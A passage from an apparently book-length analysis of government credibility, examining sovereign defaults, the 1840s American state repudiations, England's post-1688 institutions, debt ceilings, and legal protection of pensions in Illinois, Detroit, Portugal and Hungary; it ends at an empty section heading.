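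Lenders can lose so often and still profit because they charge high interest rates. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of 100 bonds that pay 8 percent after inflation. If four default each year and she loses 45 percent on each, she loses 1.8 percent of the portfolio, which leaves a return of about 6 percent.

These returns make permanent exclusion hard to believe, because they give lenders good reason to come back. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to pay 100, paying was worthwhile only if distrust would last at least about 36 years. The average return also does little to protect someone with a single claim. An investor with bonds from 91 countries can offset one default with the interest from the others, but a promisee who depends on one state can't, and may have received no extra interest for taking the risk.

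### The price of a larger haircut

Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch found that lenders distinguish between mild and severe defaults. In *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013), they measured creditors' losses, or haircuts, in 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010. The average haircut was 37 percent, well below Greece's in 2012. Haircuts 22 percentage points larger were associated with borrowing costs about 1.5 points higher in the first year afterwards and about 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. Countries that imposed larger haircuts also waited longer to borrow again.

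On a debt of $10 billion, a haircut 22 percentage points larger saves the government $2.2 billion. Assuming the penalty falls steadily in between, the government would pay only about $0.5 billion more in interest over five years, even if it had to refinance the whole $10 billion at the higher rates. So higher interest alone probably wouldn't deter it from imposing the larger haircut, though a long period without any credit might. Part of the difference in rates may also reflect a country's condition rather than its reputation, because the governments that impose the largest haircuts are often in the worst trouble. Cruces and Trebesch adjust for this as far as their data allow.

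### Defaults that are hard to count

The Bank of Canada and the Bank of England keep a database of the debts on which governments are in default. They started it in 2014 because few people had tried to total these debts systematically, according to Beers, Ndukwe and colleagues (2023) in *BoC–BoE sovereign default database*. The Bank of Canada's *BoC–BoE Sovereign Default Database* (2025) reports that the dollar value of debt in default fell, and it adds data on defaults on official loans from China.

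Such a decline doesn't necessarily mean that governments are keeping more promises. If creditors accept $6 billion for $10 billion of defaulted debt, the amount in default falls by $10 billion because they have agreed to lose $4 billion.

Defaults on domestic debt are harder to find than defaults on foreign debt. When a government misses a payment on a foreign bond, the bond's price falls in London or New York and its holders complain in public. At home, a government can default by changing the law, converting savings into another currency, delaying payments to its suppliers or letting inflation reduce what it owes. A researcher looking only for missed payments would not have counted the American breach of the gold clause.

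Counts therefore depend heavily on definitions. Reinhart and Rogoff found at least 68 domestic defaults since 1800, about a quarter as many as the external defaults they counted, but they think many more domestic defaults went unrecorded. The two central banks are still revising their figures, and their 2024 edition revisited defaults on local-currency debt. Meyer and her colleagues study only foreign-currency bonds, so their results provide little evidence about promises that a government can rewrite under its own law.

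### The American states in the 1840s

The defaults by American states in the 1840s are an unusually clean test of the theory of reputation, because creditors had few other ways to make the states pay. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, explains that the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution kept foreign creditors from recovering their money in federal court. They also couldn't impose an embargo on one state inside a large national economy.

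Britain would not use force for its investors either. The Rothschilds drafted a protest about Mississippi's debt and asked the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to pass it on to Washington. He refused because British subjects bought foreign securities "at their own risk" (quoted from the historian Reginald McGrane in Lemieux 2012, *The American States' Debt Crisis of the 1840s*). Some Americans still feared an invasion. In 1843 the former president John Quincy Adams proposed that a state whose unpaid debts led to war should lose its place in the Union and any right to federal help. No invasion came, but fear of war may have influenced a few votes.

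Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, put the total debt of the U.S. states in 1841 at $198 million. The states had borrowed more than half of this since 1837, mainly for canals, railways and banks. Eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 and 1842.

| Borrower | Debt per person, 1841 | After the default |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | $74.07 | Repudiated its bank bonds in 1842 |
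| Louisiana | $68.14 | Resumed payment in 1844, but not on bonds for three banks |
| Maryland | $32.37 | Resumed in 1848 |
| Illinois | $28.42 | Resumed in 1846 |
| Arkansas | $27.31 | Resumed in 1869, later repudiated part |
| Michigan | $26.47 | Resumed in 1846, later repudiated part |
| Pennsylvania | $19.32 | Resumed in 1845 |
| Mississippi | $18.62 | Repudiated from 1842 |
| Indiana | $18.59 | Resumed in 1847 |

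Wallis and colleagues count five borrowers that repudiated some or all of their debt. In an earlier paper, *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, they counted four. Louisiana shows why the number can vary. It never formally repudiated the $21 million of bonds it had issued for three banks, but it told bondholders to pursue the banks' mortgages first and never paid them any interest.

English found that most of the states eventually repaid in full, apparently to keep their access to credit. States with lower debts per person tended to resume payment and make up the missed interest, while those with higher debts more often repudiated their debts or settled for less than they owed.

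Repayment could be politically difficult, since voters had to accept a new tax to pay bondholders who couldn't have forced the state to pay. Pennsylvania had paid interest on its old loans by taking out new ones, hoping canal tolls would eventually cover the cost. Neither it nor Maryland had a property tax when the crisis began. Both introduced one and paid bondholders in full with back interest, according to slides from the Atlanta Fed. Property taxes rose from under 2 percent of Pennsylvania's revenue in 1835–1841 to 37 percent in the following seven years.

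English's explanation is plausible, but nine defaulters are a small sample. European banks also used money and political influence to press the states to resume payment, so the threat of losing credit was not the only pressure. But that threat is a likely reason legislators listened to the banks at all.

Lenders also didn't punish defaulters as consistently as the simple theory requires. *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints* reports that many defaulting states could borrow again fairly soon and on good terms, which it links to changes in their constitutions. Louisiana borrowed to build railways in the 1850s despite its unpaid bonds. Lenders had at first distrusted every American state, including those that kept paying. A state that shares its reputation with others bears only part of the damage from its own default and can suffer for other states' defaults.

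### Why Mississippi never paid

Mississippi is the hardest case for English's explanation because it owed less per person than Pennsylvania but repudiated all of its debt. That debt was $2 million of bonds for the Planters' Bank and $5 million for the Union Bank. The state had pledged its faith for the Union Bank bonds but expected the bank to pay the interest out of its profits.

The bank lent mostly to the planters who owned its shares, and it failed soon after the price of their land fell. In 1841 the legislature passed a resolution against repudiation, but the next election changed its membership, and large majorities in both chambers then supported repudiation.

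Mississippi's legislators justified repudiating the Union Bank bonds by citing defects in how the state had issued them. The state's constitution required two successive legislatures to pass any bill that authorised borrowing. Both had passed this one, but ten days after the second vote the legislature changed the bill, and it passed the new version only once. That version also forbade selling the bonds below face value. The buyer, the banker Nicholas Biddle, agreed to pay in instalments over the following year, although interest started at once. The state would therefore owe interest on money it had not yet received, so in effect it had sold the bonds at a discount.

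Wallis and colleagues call these objections technicalities and suspect that the real reason was anger at the bank, which they think had in some sense robbed the state. Mississippi could have paid, since interest on the Union Bank bonds was $250,000 a year at 5 percent and property taxes alone would have covered it. But most voters had never expected to pay and had gained little from the bank. Florida's governor made the same complaint about banks there, asking what right "a few hundred stockholders" had to burden everyone else with debt.

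Thies argues that Mississippi's courts gave creditors too little protection because voters elected the judges for short terms. That may explain how private debtors avoided paying the state's banks, but it is less convincing for the bonds. Mississippi's own courts ruled against the state on both bond issues, as Time reports. Its highest court upheld the Union Bank bonds in *State v. Johnson* in 1853, but the state still didn't pay. In 1875 it amended its constitution to repudiate the debt, according to an interview with Thies on New Hampshire Public Radio (2015).

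Monaco, which had acquired some of the bonds, tried to sue Mississippi in 1933. Because Monaco was a foreign country and not a private creditor, the wording of the Eleventh Amendment didn't clearly bar its suit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 1934 that Monaco couldn't sue either, according to *Repudiation of State Debts* on Encyclopedia.com.

### What a state expects to need

Indiana's position helps explain why states with similar debts behaved so differently. By 1839 it had 491 miles of canals, roads and railways finished or under contract. Construction stopped when its lenders failed, and the state would need more credit to complete the work. Mississippi had put its borrowed money into banks that collapsed, so it had no projects to complete. Reputation protects creditors best when a government borrows repeatedly and has plans that depend on the next loan.

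Lenders also have to be able to recognise a breach. Everyone could see that Pennsylvania had missed its interest payments and that it later paid them. Mississippi had a legal argument that its promise had never been valid, and Louisiana could say that bondholders should go to the banks first. These arguments did not satisfy the creditors, but they let voters feel they were refusing a fraudulent claim rather than breaking their word.

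Finally, reputation restrains a government only if it expects to need the same kind of trust again. The US government has been in breach of its nuclear waste contracts since 1998, yet investors still buy Treasury bonds, presumably because they see little connection between storing spent fuel and paying interest. A creditor with an unusual claim therefore can't rely on a state's good record with its bondholders. Such a creditor needs other people with similar claims to be watching, and needs the state to want something from them.

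## Dividing power: parliaments, courts and creditors in government

Charles II of England stopped paying his lenders in January 1672, although he had every reason to expect that he would need to borrow again. He wanted the money for a war against the Dutch, and he could keep it without a vote in Parliament. His main creditors in this default, known as the Stop of the Exchequer, were London goldsmiths who had lent him their depositors' savings. The Crown later replaced their short-term notes with long-term debt, but *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) notes that much of the interest was still unpaid when the Glorious Revolution removed Charles's brother James II in 1688.

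The goldsmiths then sued the Crown in the Bankers' Case and won in the House of Lords in 1700. But in 1701 Parliament, which had to provide the money, cut their interest from 6 percent to 3 and let the Crown clear the debt whenever it chose by repaying half the principal.

The goldsmiths still lost about half of their claim, even though a king could no longer stop payments alone. But they were collecting on an old royal debt, whereas the best-known argument for dividing power concerns loans that Parliament itself guaranteed.

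### The argument about 1688

North and Weingast think that rulers can earn trust either by behaving well for a long time or by accepting rules that stop them behaving badly. They doubt that good behaviour lasts, because a king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about the loans he might want in ten years. He is therefore most likely to break his word when his debts are largest.

England's Stuart kings, who ruled from 1603, were always short of money. In 1617 the Crown received £450,000 and spent £486,000. It covered such gaps by selling royal land, which reduced its later income, and by demanding loans under threat. It borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

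After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges who displeased them. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, and North and Weingast argue that it had no incentive to start confiscating wealth itself. They attribute this to the new institutions as a whole, since the Crown could still check Parliament and independent judges could protect property against both. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) objects that the revolution only moved the problem from the Crown to Parliament, which can still repeal any promise it makes.

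Lenders behaved as though something had changed. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. Prices rose only a little over 20 percent between 1690 and 1710, so the government was not inflating its debts away.

The fall in interest rates is the weaker part of this evidence. Sussman and Yafeh's reply, also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution, and that wars and political instability kept moving it. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, adds that England took more than thirty years to borrow as cheaply as the province of Holland. Returns on land had also been falling across Europe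 for centuries, so some of the decline in English rates would probably have happened anyway.

The growth in borrowing is stronger evidence. A government that borrows ten times as much would normally have to pay a higher interest rate, so even a flat rate would suggest that lenders trusted it more.

### When a veto causes a default

North and Weingast's argument depends on veto players, who can block a breach. Stasavage accepts that having more of them helps on average, but argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient to protect creditors. A single assembly can be trustworthy if creditors control it, while several offer little protection if they are all controlled by landowners who would rather not pay taxes.

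Veto players can also cause a default when the state needs a new decision to keep its promise. Suppose three bodies must agree to any change, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of supporting repudiation. All three will support it less than 3 percent of the time, so divided power protects a promise that the state can keep by doing nothing. But suppose revenue falls and the state can pay its creditors only with a new tax. If each body has an 80 percent chance of supporting the tax, it passes only 51 percent of the time, and otherwise the state defaults.

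After 1688 most members of both houses of the English Parliament were landowners, who paid the land tax that serviced the debt. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 percent of the Commons. Stasavage attributes the financiers' influence to their place in the Whig party, whose landowners wanted their support on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. The party was unusually disciplined for its time. More than 85 percent of MPs never voted across party lines, and a Whig majority raised taxes on land although most of its members owned some.

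The Tories were hostile to the growing debt and to the Bank of England, a private company that Parliament had created in 1694 to lend to the government. They won the Commons by a landslide in October 1710. Between July, when a Tory ministry was forming, and early November, the Bank's shares fell by 20 percent. The government had to pay noticeably more for long-term loans, and in 1711 it made holders of its overdue navy debts accept shares in the new South Sea Company instead of payment. When the Whigs returned to power in 1714–15, interest rates fell lower than they had been even in earlier periods of peace.

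Stasavage also ran a regression on loans from 1690 to 1730, allowing for the amount borrowed, inflation and the general downward trend in interest rates. He found that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. He had few observations, and a long war may have contributed to both the Tories' victory and the higher rates by making voters and lenders nervous. But England had been at war since 1702, so war alone doesn't explain why rates rose in 1710.

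### Assemblies that preferred default

In 1715, with the French treasury nearly empty, the duc de Saint-Simon urged the Regent to summon the Estates General, the national assembly, because he expected it to choose default. He reasoned that most of its members would come from the provinces, while the king's creditors were financiers in Paris. The assembly would sacrifice the creditors to avoid new taxes, and the Regent would escape the blame. Some historians, by contrast, think France's kings kept defaulting because the country had no parliament like England's.

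The Regent defaulted without calling the Estates General, so nobody can know whether Saint-Simon was right. But there was a precedent in 1576, when the Crown asked the Estates General for taxes to keep paying its bonds. The provincial majority refused and suggested that the king use half of the interest he owed for other purposes (Stasavage 2015, *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*).

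Much of the same paper concerns Europe's self-governing cities, which borrowed long-term about three centuries before its kings could. Merchants bought most of the cities' debt, and the general population paid for it through taxes on goods. When merchants held more than half the seats on a city's council, the city's interest rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower. Economic crises could explain this if they both drove merchants from office and raised rates, but the result held when Stasavage controlled for changes in city population.

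He found a similar pattern in eleven European states between 1789 and 1913. His estimates imply that a country paying 6 percent would eventually have paid about 5.4 percent if its ministers answered to parliament and fewer than half of men could vote. If most men could vote, it would have paid about 7.1 percent. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because the first is not statistically significant in most versions of his test.

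In these cases governments became more trustworthy to creditors partly by giving taxpayers less say. It is unclear whether this was good for the country as a whole, and Stasavage doesn't claim that it was. A promise that depends on this arrangement becomes less safe when more people get the vote.

### Parliament's hold on the king

In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) accepts that the revolution was a turning point but thinks it protected Parliament more than private property. Parliament had been reluctant to vote taxes because it could not control how kings spent them. After 1688 it granted most taxes for short periods, gained the power to block new government debt, and began to hold ministers responsible for what the Crown did. William III, who succeeded James, received the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then a year.

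Cox measured how much of each king's income Parliament could threaten to end. William's income averaged £2,897,777 a year, and Cox treats £691,836 of it as permanent. The remaining £2.2 million could lapse within a year. Discounted at 10 percent, that was worth about £2 million, or 69 percent of his average income. James's share was 7 percent, because Parliament had granted him most of his revenue for life.

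Between 1665 and 1685 English tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year and drifted slightly downward. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. War with France explains some of the increase, but England was at peace in 1700. Cox's account also makes sense of the puzzling evidence on interest, because a state with three times the revenue can safely carry much more debt, even if lenders don't think it has become more honest.

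### Limits that states set themselves

After the defaults of the early 1840s, twenty American states wrote borrowing limits into their constitutions between 1842 and 1860. Illinois, for example, allowed its legislature to borrow no more than $50,000 to cover shortfalls. Any further debt, except to repel an invasion, needed a majority in a general election, which in effect gave voters a veto. Many states also required new taxes to accompany new debt and stopped buying shares in banks and railways.

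Beach (2017), in *Do Markets Reward Constitutional Reform?*, tested whether investors trusted these limits. He compared the prices of a reforming state's bonds before and after the change with those of other states' bonds in the same months. States are unlikely to have timed reform to match other good news, because the time it took was unpredictable, ranging from four months after a constitutional convention opened in New Jersey to thirteen in Ohio.

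| States | Change in bond prices in the year after reform | After allowing for each state's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Had defaulted | +12% | +4% |
| Had not defaulted | −4.5% | −1.4% |

The 4 percent gain is modest. It would raise the price of a Pennsylvania bond paying $5 a year from $85 to about $88.40 and lower its yield from about 5.9 percent to 5.7. Beach suggests that investors took reform by a state with a clean record as a sign of hidden trouble, but he treats the result for those states cautiously, partly because their bonds had been trading at a premium before reform. Only nine states in his sample have prices from both before and after reform.

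These clauses limited new debt but did not forbid repudiation. Existing bondholders gained because fewer new creditors would compete with them for the same taxes. Beach's results therefore show that investors put some value on a constitutional debt limit, but not that they would have trusted a constitutional promise never to default.

### A ceiling that governments can raise

Modern governments often set debt ceilings and then raise them. In *Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Arce and Villa (2026) argue that a ceiling still helps as long as raising it is costly.

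In their simplest model, one government borrows in the first period, its successor borrows in the second, and all the debt falls due in the third. If total debt is a share d of income in the third period, the chance of repayment is √(1−d). Lenders recover nothing in a default and charge only enough interest to cover that risk, so the price of a bond that promises to pay 1 is also √(1−d).

Suppose income will be 100, the first government issues bonds promising 20, and everyone expects its successor to issue another 16. Debt will then be 36, the price is √0.64 = 0.80, and the first government raises 16. But the successor may prefer to issue 31, which raises the debt to 51 and lowers the price to 0.70. The earlier lenders bear part of the loss. Lenders who foresee this pay the first government only 14.

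The first government can avoid the lower price by announcing a ceiling of 16 on its successor's borrowing, if the penalty for exceeding it is large enough to make the successor comply fully. A smaller penalty only reduces the extra borrowing. But a government facing an emergency may need to borrow more, and a ceiling that is too rigid can push it into default.

Arce and Villa also compared the borrowing costs of 57 countries up to 2019. Countries with fiscal rules paid about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points less than otherwise similar ones, or $40 million to $60 million a year on $10 billion of debt. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because governments may adopt them when they are becoming more careful anyway.

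### Why anyone obeys the text

This model depends entirely on there being a penalty for breaking the ceiling, and Arce and Villa assume that there is one. They suggest that a party that breaks its promise may be less likely to win re-election. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks more generally what makes constitutions binding. It isn't obvious what could stop a popular president or a large majority from breaking one, since a court order, like the constitution itself, works only if the people with power choose to obey it.

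Levinson looks mainly to the interests of powerful groups to explain why governments obey limits on their power. These groups may accept limits that also restrain their rivals. In a published response, Chafetz adds that some officials feel morally obliged to follow the community's rules.

Written rules can help people act on either motive by making a breach obvious. After 1688 Parliament banned the Crown from keeping a peacetime army without its consent. Cox points out that a king who planned to crush Parliament would have had to break this law early, giving his opponents time to organise. A debt limit of $50,000 works similarly, because any newspaper can check it. But an obvious breach deters nobody if most people want it, as in Mississippi, which wrote its repudiation into its constitution.

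### What independent institutions add

In 1716 the Scottish financier John Law founded a bank in France, modeled partly on the Bank of England. The Regent could close it whenever he liked, so Law had good reason to keep him happy. Law issued far too many banknotes, prices in Paris rose by 70 percent in about a year, and the real value of the government's debts collapsed. Law's delegated authority was supposed to restrain the Regent, but it was worth little because the Regent could take it away.

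The Bank of England was much better protected. A growing share of the government's money passed through it, so it could cut off funds if the government stopped paying its debts. Changing its privileges required an act of Parliament. Between 1701 and 1708 the Whigs lacked control of the Commons, but they were strong enough in the Lords to protect the Bank, and interest rates stayed low. In effect, the Bank let creditors defend themselves by blocking bills in one house, when they would otherwise have needed a majority in both.

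Even that veto was not entirely secure. In 1712 Queen Anne created twelve Tory peers, which ended the Whig majority in the Lords. Argentina's government similarly gained a friendlier Supreme Court after most of the justices who had ruled for depositors left. An independent body protects a promise best when disabling it takes more people or more time than breaking the promise would.

Courts control no money, so they usually have less leverage than the Bank did, as the goldsmiths found. Law argues that courts also depend on a reputation for being obeyed, so they risk losing some power when they rule against a government that may ignore them. Courts are most useful against an official or a temporary majority that would rather comply than openly defy a judge.

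Delay alone can be valuable because governments change. The Tories controlled the Commons for only about four years after their landslide, and the Bank still had its charter when the Whigs returned.

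## Legal protection of pensions and social insurance

A court can strike down a law that cuts a promised payment, even if it can't make the legislature vote money. Pensions are a good test of how much this power protects people, because governments have promised similar retirement incomes by ordinary statute, contract and constitutional clause.

### Nestor's benefits

Workers and their employers pay for Social Security, the US federal pension programme, mainly through a 12.4 percent payroll tax, but paying the tax does not guarantee a pension. Ephram Nestor, who had come from Bulgaria in 1913, qualified for old-age benefits in November 1955. The following July the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. A 1954 law ended benefits for people deported on such grounds, so his payments stopped.

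In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a district judge's ruling that Congress had taken property Nestor had already earned. The buyer of a private annuity gets a contractual right in return for his premiums, but a Social Security benefit depends on a worker's earnings record, not on the tax he paid. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the programme. The Court thought that treating benefits as property rights would make the programme too rigid to adapt to changing conditions.

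The Constitution still forbids arbitrary cuts, but only those "utterly lacking in rational justification". The Court suggested that Congress might have wanted pensions to support spending inside the United States. Because the Court said it didn't matter whether Congress had actually thought of this, almost any cut would pass the test.

A stronger promise from Congress would probably not make Social Security benefits more secure. Bills introduced in 2005 would have given retirees certificates guaranteeing their benefits for life. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Reform* concludes that a later Congress could probably override such a guarantee, because retirees would have given nothing in exchange for it, whereas the soldiers in *Lynch* had paid for their insurance.

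### When the trust fund runs short

The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement trust fund can pay full benefits until 2032. After that, its income would cover 78 percent of benefits, so someone due $2,000 a month would get $1,560. *Social Security's Finances* (Dahl, 2026), testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, projects a larger cut, averaging 28 percent from 2033 to 2036.

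The retiree would still be legally entitled to the missing $440. But the Social Security Act allows payment only from the trust funds, so the Antideficiency Act would stop officials from paying the difference. Current law doesn't specify how to divide the shortfall among beneficiaries. The agency could pay everyone a reduced amount and owe the rest.

In 2015 the Congressional Research Service thought that retirees who sued for the unpaid part of their benefits would probably lose. The health insurers' victory in 2020 might not help them much, because the Affordable Care Act had not limited payment to one fund. Retirees might also be unable to collect from the Judgment Fund, since an empty trust fund could still count as another source of payment. They might therefore have to wait for the trust fund to refill, and the trustees expect its costs to exceed its income for the rest of the century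 unless Congress acts.

Huston (2026), in *Social Security*, recounts that Congress rescued the programme in 1983, when it was months from being unable to pay full benefits, by raising revenue and cutting costs. One change gradually raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, starting with people who were then about 45. They had been paying into the programme for years on the assumption that they could retire at 65, but they had time to adjust.

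The next rescue will be harder than the one in 1983 because the long-term shortfall is now 4.42 percent of taxable wages, up from 1.82 percent before the 1983 law. Congress widened the shortfall somewhat in 2025 by cutting income taxes, including the taxes retirees pay on their benefits, which help finance the trust funds.

### California's contracts

State and local employees whose pensions were promised by statute have sometimes fared no better. In a 1937 case that the Congressional Research Service discusses, a retired teacher's annuity was cut from $1,500 to $500, although the law had promised the larger sum "annually and for life". The Supreme Court upheld the cut, presuming that a statute sets policy and doesn't create a contract.

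California's courts treat public pensions as contracts. *Alameda and the Road Ahead for the California Rule* traces this rule to *Kern v. City of Long Beach*, a case from the late 1940s. If the state makes an employee's pension worse, it generally has to provide a comparable new advantage, and the change must help the pension system function. The rule also covers benefits for years the employee has not yet worked. By contrast, a private American employer can usually reduce the pension benefits its staff will earn from future work, but not those they have already earned.

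In 2013 California stopped public employees from buying pension credit for years they had not worked. The state's Supreme Court upheld this change in *Cal Fire* in 2019. It held that the option to buy credit had never been part of the employees' contract, so it didn't need to reconsider the state's rule protecting pension benefits as contract rights.

The *Alameda* case of July 2020 concerned another part of the reform, which limited the kinds of pay that count toward a pension. Suppose an employee retires on 60 percent of a final salary of $100,000. If she cashes in $15,000 of saved leave in her last year and it all counts, her pension rises from $60,000 to $69,000 a year for life. Hanson Bridgett's *California Supreme Court Upholds Pension Reform Changes As Constitutional* (2020) explains that the state could close such loopholes without offering employees anything in return, because a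 comparable benefit would have let the abuse continue.

Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court validates some steps to limit public pension liability* (2020) reports that the court unanimously refused requests to abandon the rule. The two decisions therefore narrowed the rule only slightly. An ordinary cut to the pension formula for current employees would still need an offset. But the court left room for changes that respond to a proven threat to a pension system's survival, and it has not yet decided how serious the threat must be.

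### Illinois puts it in the constitution

Illinois has protected public pensions in its constitution since 1970. The clause, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Illinois Pension Reform*, makes membership of a pension system "an enforceable contractual relationship, the benefits of which shall not be diminished or impaired".

Illinois nevertheless underfunded its pensions for decades. In December 2013 it passed a law reducing benefits, partly through smaller annual increases, for members of four of its five pension systems who had joined before 2011. The state argued that in a fiscal emergency a state keeps an inherent "police power" to act for the public welfare, whatever its constitution says about pensions.

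The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in May 2015 in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (Karmeier, 2015). It struck down the whole law because the cuts were its main purpose. Skeel (2015), a law professor, was surprised by the ruling's breadth, which suggested to him that Illinois could never reduce the pensions of current or retired employees, however bad its finances became. In 2016 the court applied the same reasoning to a law on Chicago's pensions, although the city had argued that its workers would be better off overall with smaller but properly funded pensions.

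Chicago's argument had some merit. The court can cancel a benefit cut, but the clause doesn't put money into the pension funds, and an empty fund can't pay benefits. Illinois has more time than most debtors because it can tax a large economy.

### Detroit

Michigan's constitution has a clause much like the one in Illinois, but it did not protect Detroit's pensioners. The city filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, owing about $18 billion. In December, Judge Steven Rhodes ruled that pensions were contracts that a bankruptcy court could alter like any others, so federal bankruptcy law overrode the state's clause. A participant quoted in IFLR's *Detroit reaches historic plan of adjustment* considered this finding the most important precedent in the case.

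Detroit's offers to pensioners improved greatly over the following months (Bloomberg, 2014; Bond Case Briefs, 2014; Business Insurance, *Bargaining helps ease pension cuts for public employees in Detroit*).

| | General retirees | Police and fire retirees |
|---|---|---|
| Pension cut in the first plan, February 2014 | About 33% | 10% |
| Next offer, if retirees accepted | 26% | 6% |
| Next offer, if they refused | 34% | 14% |
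| Final pension cut | 4.5% | None |
| Final annual increase | None | About 1% instead of 2.25% |

The small final cuts understate what retirees lost because they exclude the loss of annual increases. In April the city estimated that losing all of these increases would reduce the value of a general retiree's benefits by 13 percent and a police or fire retiree's by 18 percent. By that estimate, general retirees lost about 17 percent in all. Police and fire retirees, who lost a little over half of their increases, lost about 10 percent.

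Detroit's financial creditors mostly did worse than its pensioners. The city's first plan offered holders of its general-obligation bonds 20 percent of what they were owed, although some later negotiated much better terms. Creditors with collateral were entitled to full payment, but every class without it took a loss. The final plan erased about $7 billion, or 38 percent, of the city's total debt, which *With court's approval, Detroit emerges from bankruptcy* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) gives as $18.5 billion. The 38 percent figure includes heavy cuts to retirees' health benefits, so retirees lost more overall than their pension figures show.

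The pensioners did better largely because others helped pay them. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Detroit's Bankruptcy Plan Approved*, the state, foundations, other donors and the Detroit Institute of Arts supplied $816 million. They wanted to protect pensions and stop creditors from forcing the sale of the museum's art. The money depended on retirees approving the plan, and a majority did. Bondholders, who had no similar donors, complained that the city favoured its workers because this was "politically popular", as the Los Angeles Times' *Detroit bankruptcy plan includes deep pension cuts* (2014) reported.

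The constitutional clause may have helped retirees a little in the bargaining, since they could have appealed the judge's ruling but settled instead. But it can't explain why police officers and firefighters kept more than other retirees, because it covered both groups.

### Portugal's judges and the bailout

Portugal received a €78 billion rescue loan in 2011 and promised its lenders large budget savings. Its public employees and pensioners traditionally received 14 monthly payments a year, including a holiday bonus and a Christmas bonus. The 2012 budget suspended both bonuses for many of them.

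In July 2012 Portugal's Constitutional Court found that the cuts violated the principle of equality. It still let them stand for that year because the government no longer had time to find other savings and needed the lenders' money, according to a European judgment published by BAILII.

Portugal's government suspended the holiday bonus again in 2013, cutting recipients' annual income by about 7 percent. This time the court made the government pay it. On 5 April the court struck down four of the nine measures before it, eliminating about €1.5 billion in planned savings, according to JURIST's *Portugal court finds provisions of 2013 budget unconstitutional* (2013). According to Mondaq, the judges objected that private-sector employees had made no equivalent sacrifice. They left in place a surcharge of 3.5 to 10 percent on pensions above €1,350 a month.

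In December 2013 all 13 judges rejected a cut of around 10 percent to former civil servants' pensions above €600 a month. Agence Europe's *New cut in austerity programme* (2013) reports that they based the decision on a constitutional principle of trust, which means roughly that people may rely on the state not to upset their settled expectations without good reason.

Neither principle fixes a pension at a particular amount, as the Illinois clause does. The government could still make cuts, but it had to justify whom they affected and how suddenly they took effect. When another ruling removed about €500 million of savings in 2014, the government announced new austerity measures to replace them, Eurofound reports. The ruling protected the people affected by the original cuts, but the replacement measures moved the cost to others.

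### Hungary's private accounts

Under a 1998 reform, Hungarian workers paid part of their pension contributions into private funds, which seemed more secure than a government promise. By 2010, about three million people had built up some 3 trillion forints in these funds.

In October 2010 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced that the state would keep these contributions, about 30 billion forints a month, for 14 months. The Orange Files' *Nationalization of Private Pension Funds* says he wanted to meet budget deficit targets. A law of 13 December then targeted the savings themselves. Members had until the end of January 2011 to move back to the state system, and those who stayed in a private fund would lose most of their future rights to a state pension.

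The Hungarian government described this as a free choice, but a 24-year-old law trainee told Arab News, "I don't really have a choice in this." About 3 percent of people, or 102,000, kept their private accounts. By June the funds had handed over 2.9 trillion forints (€11.8 billion) to the government, according to IPE's *Pension funds transfer €12bn to Hungarian government* (2011).

The savers regained rights to a full state pension in return for this money, but they had exchanged assets in their own names for a promise that parliament could later change, much like the one Nestor had relied on. Several trade unions asked Hungary's Constitutional Court to annul the law as a breach of property rights. The governing party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution, and in November 2010 it had already restricted the court's power to review tax and budget laws.

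Hungary was under pressure over its deficit but was not bankrupt. The government used some of the savings of people who had not yet retired to cover a gap in the state pension fund, which helped it keep its promise to existing retirees. Young workers would not learn for decades how much the exchange had cost them.

### Law, money and votes

Illinois employees have the strongest legal protection of these groups, and Social Security recipients have among the weakest. Social Security has still paid its scheduled benefits, because it has about 70 million recipients and few politicians want to vote for cuts. But in 2032 benefits will be cut unless Congress votes to prevent it, so a deadlock, which would normally protect retirees, would hurt them.

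Comparing Illinois with Detroit best shows what a constitutional clause can do, because the clauses that applied to them are worded so similarly. Detroit had lost much of its tax base, and federal bankruptcy law let it reduce its debts, an option that states such as Illinois don't have. A constitutional clause seems to protect pensions strongly against a government that could pay but would rather not, but only weakly against one that can't.

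The legal form of a promise also helps determine who loses when the people it covers are protected. Illinois had already reduced pensions for people who joined from 2011 onwards, and California's reform gave new employees less generous terms than existing ones. These newer employees had no earlier promise to enforce, and many of them did not yet work for the state when the legislature voted. In Portugal, the cost moved to other taxpayers and users of public services.

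Politics explains more of the outcome where the law leaves governments a choice. It helps explain why Detroit's pensioners attracted outside money when its bondholders did not, and why Hungary took workers' savings but spared pensioners. It probably also explains why Nestor lost his whole pension. *Flemming* gave Congress much the same power over every American retiree, but Nestor was a deported former Communist and had hardly anyone in Congress to defend him.

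## Beneficiaries who defend a promise

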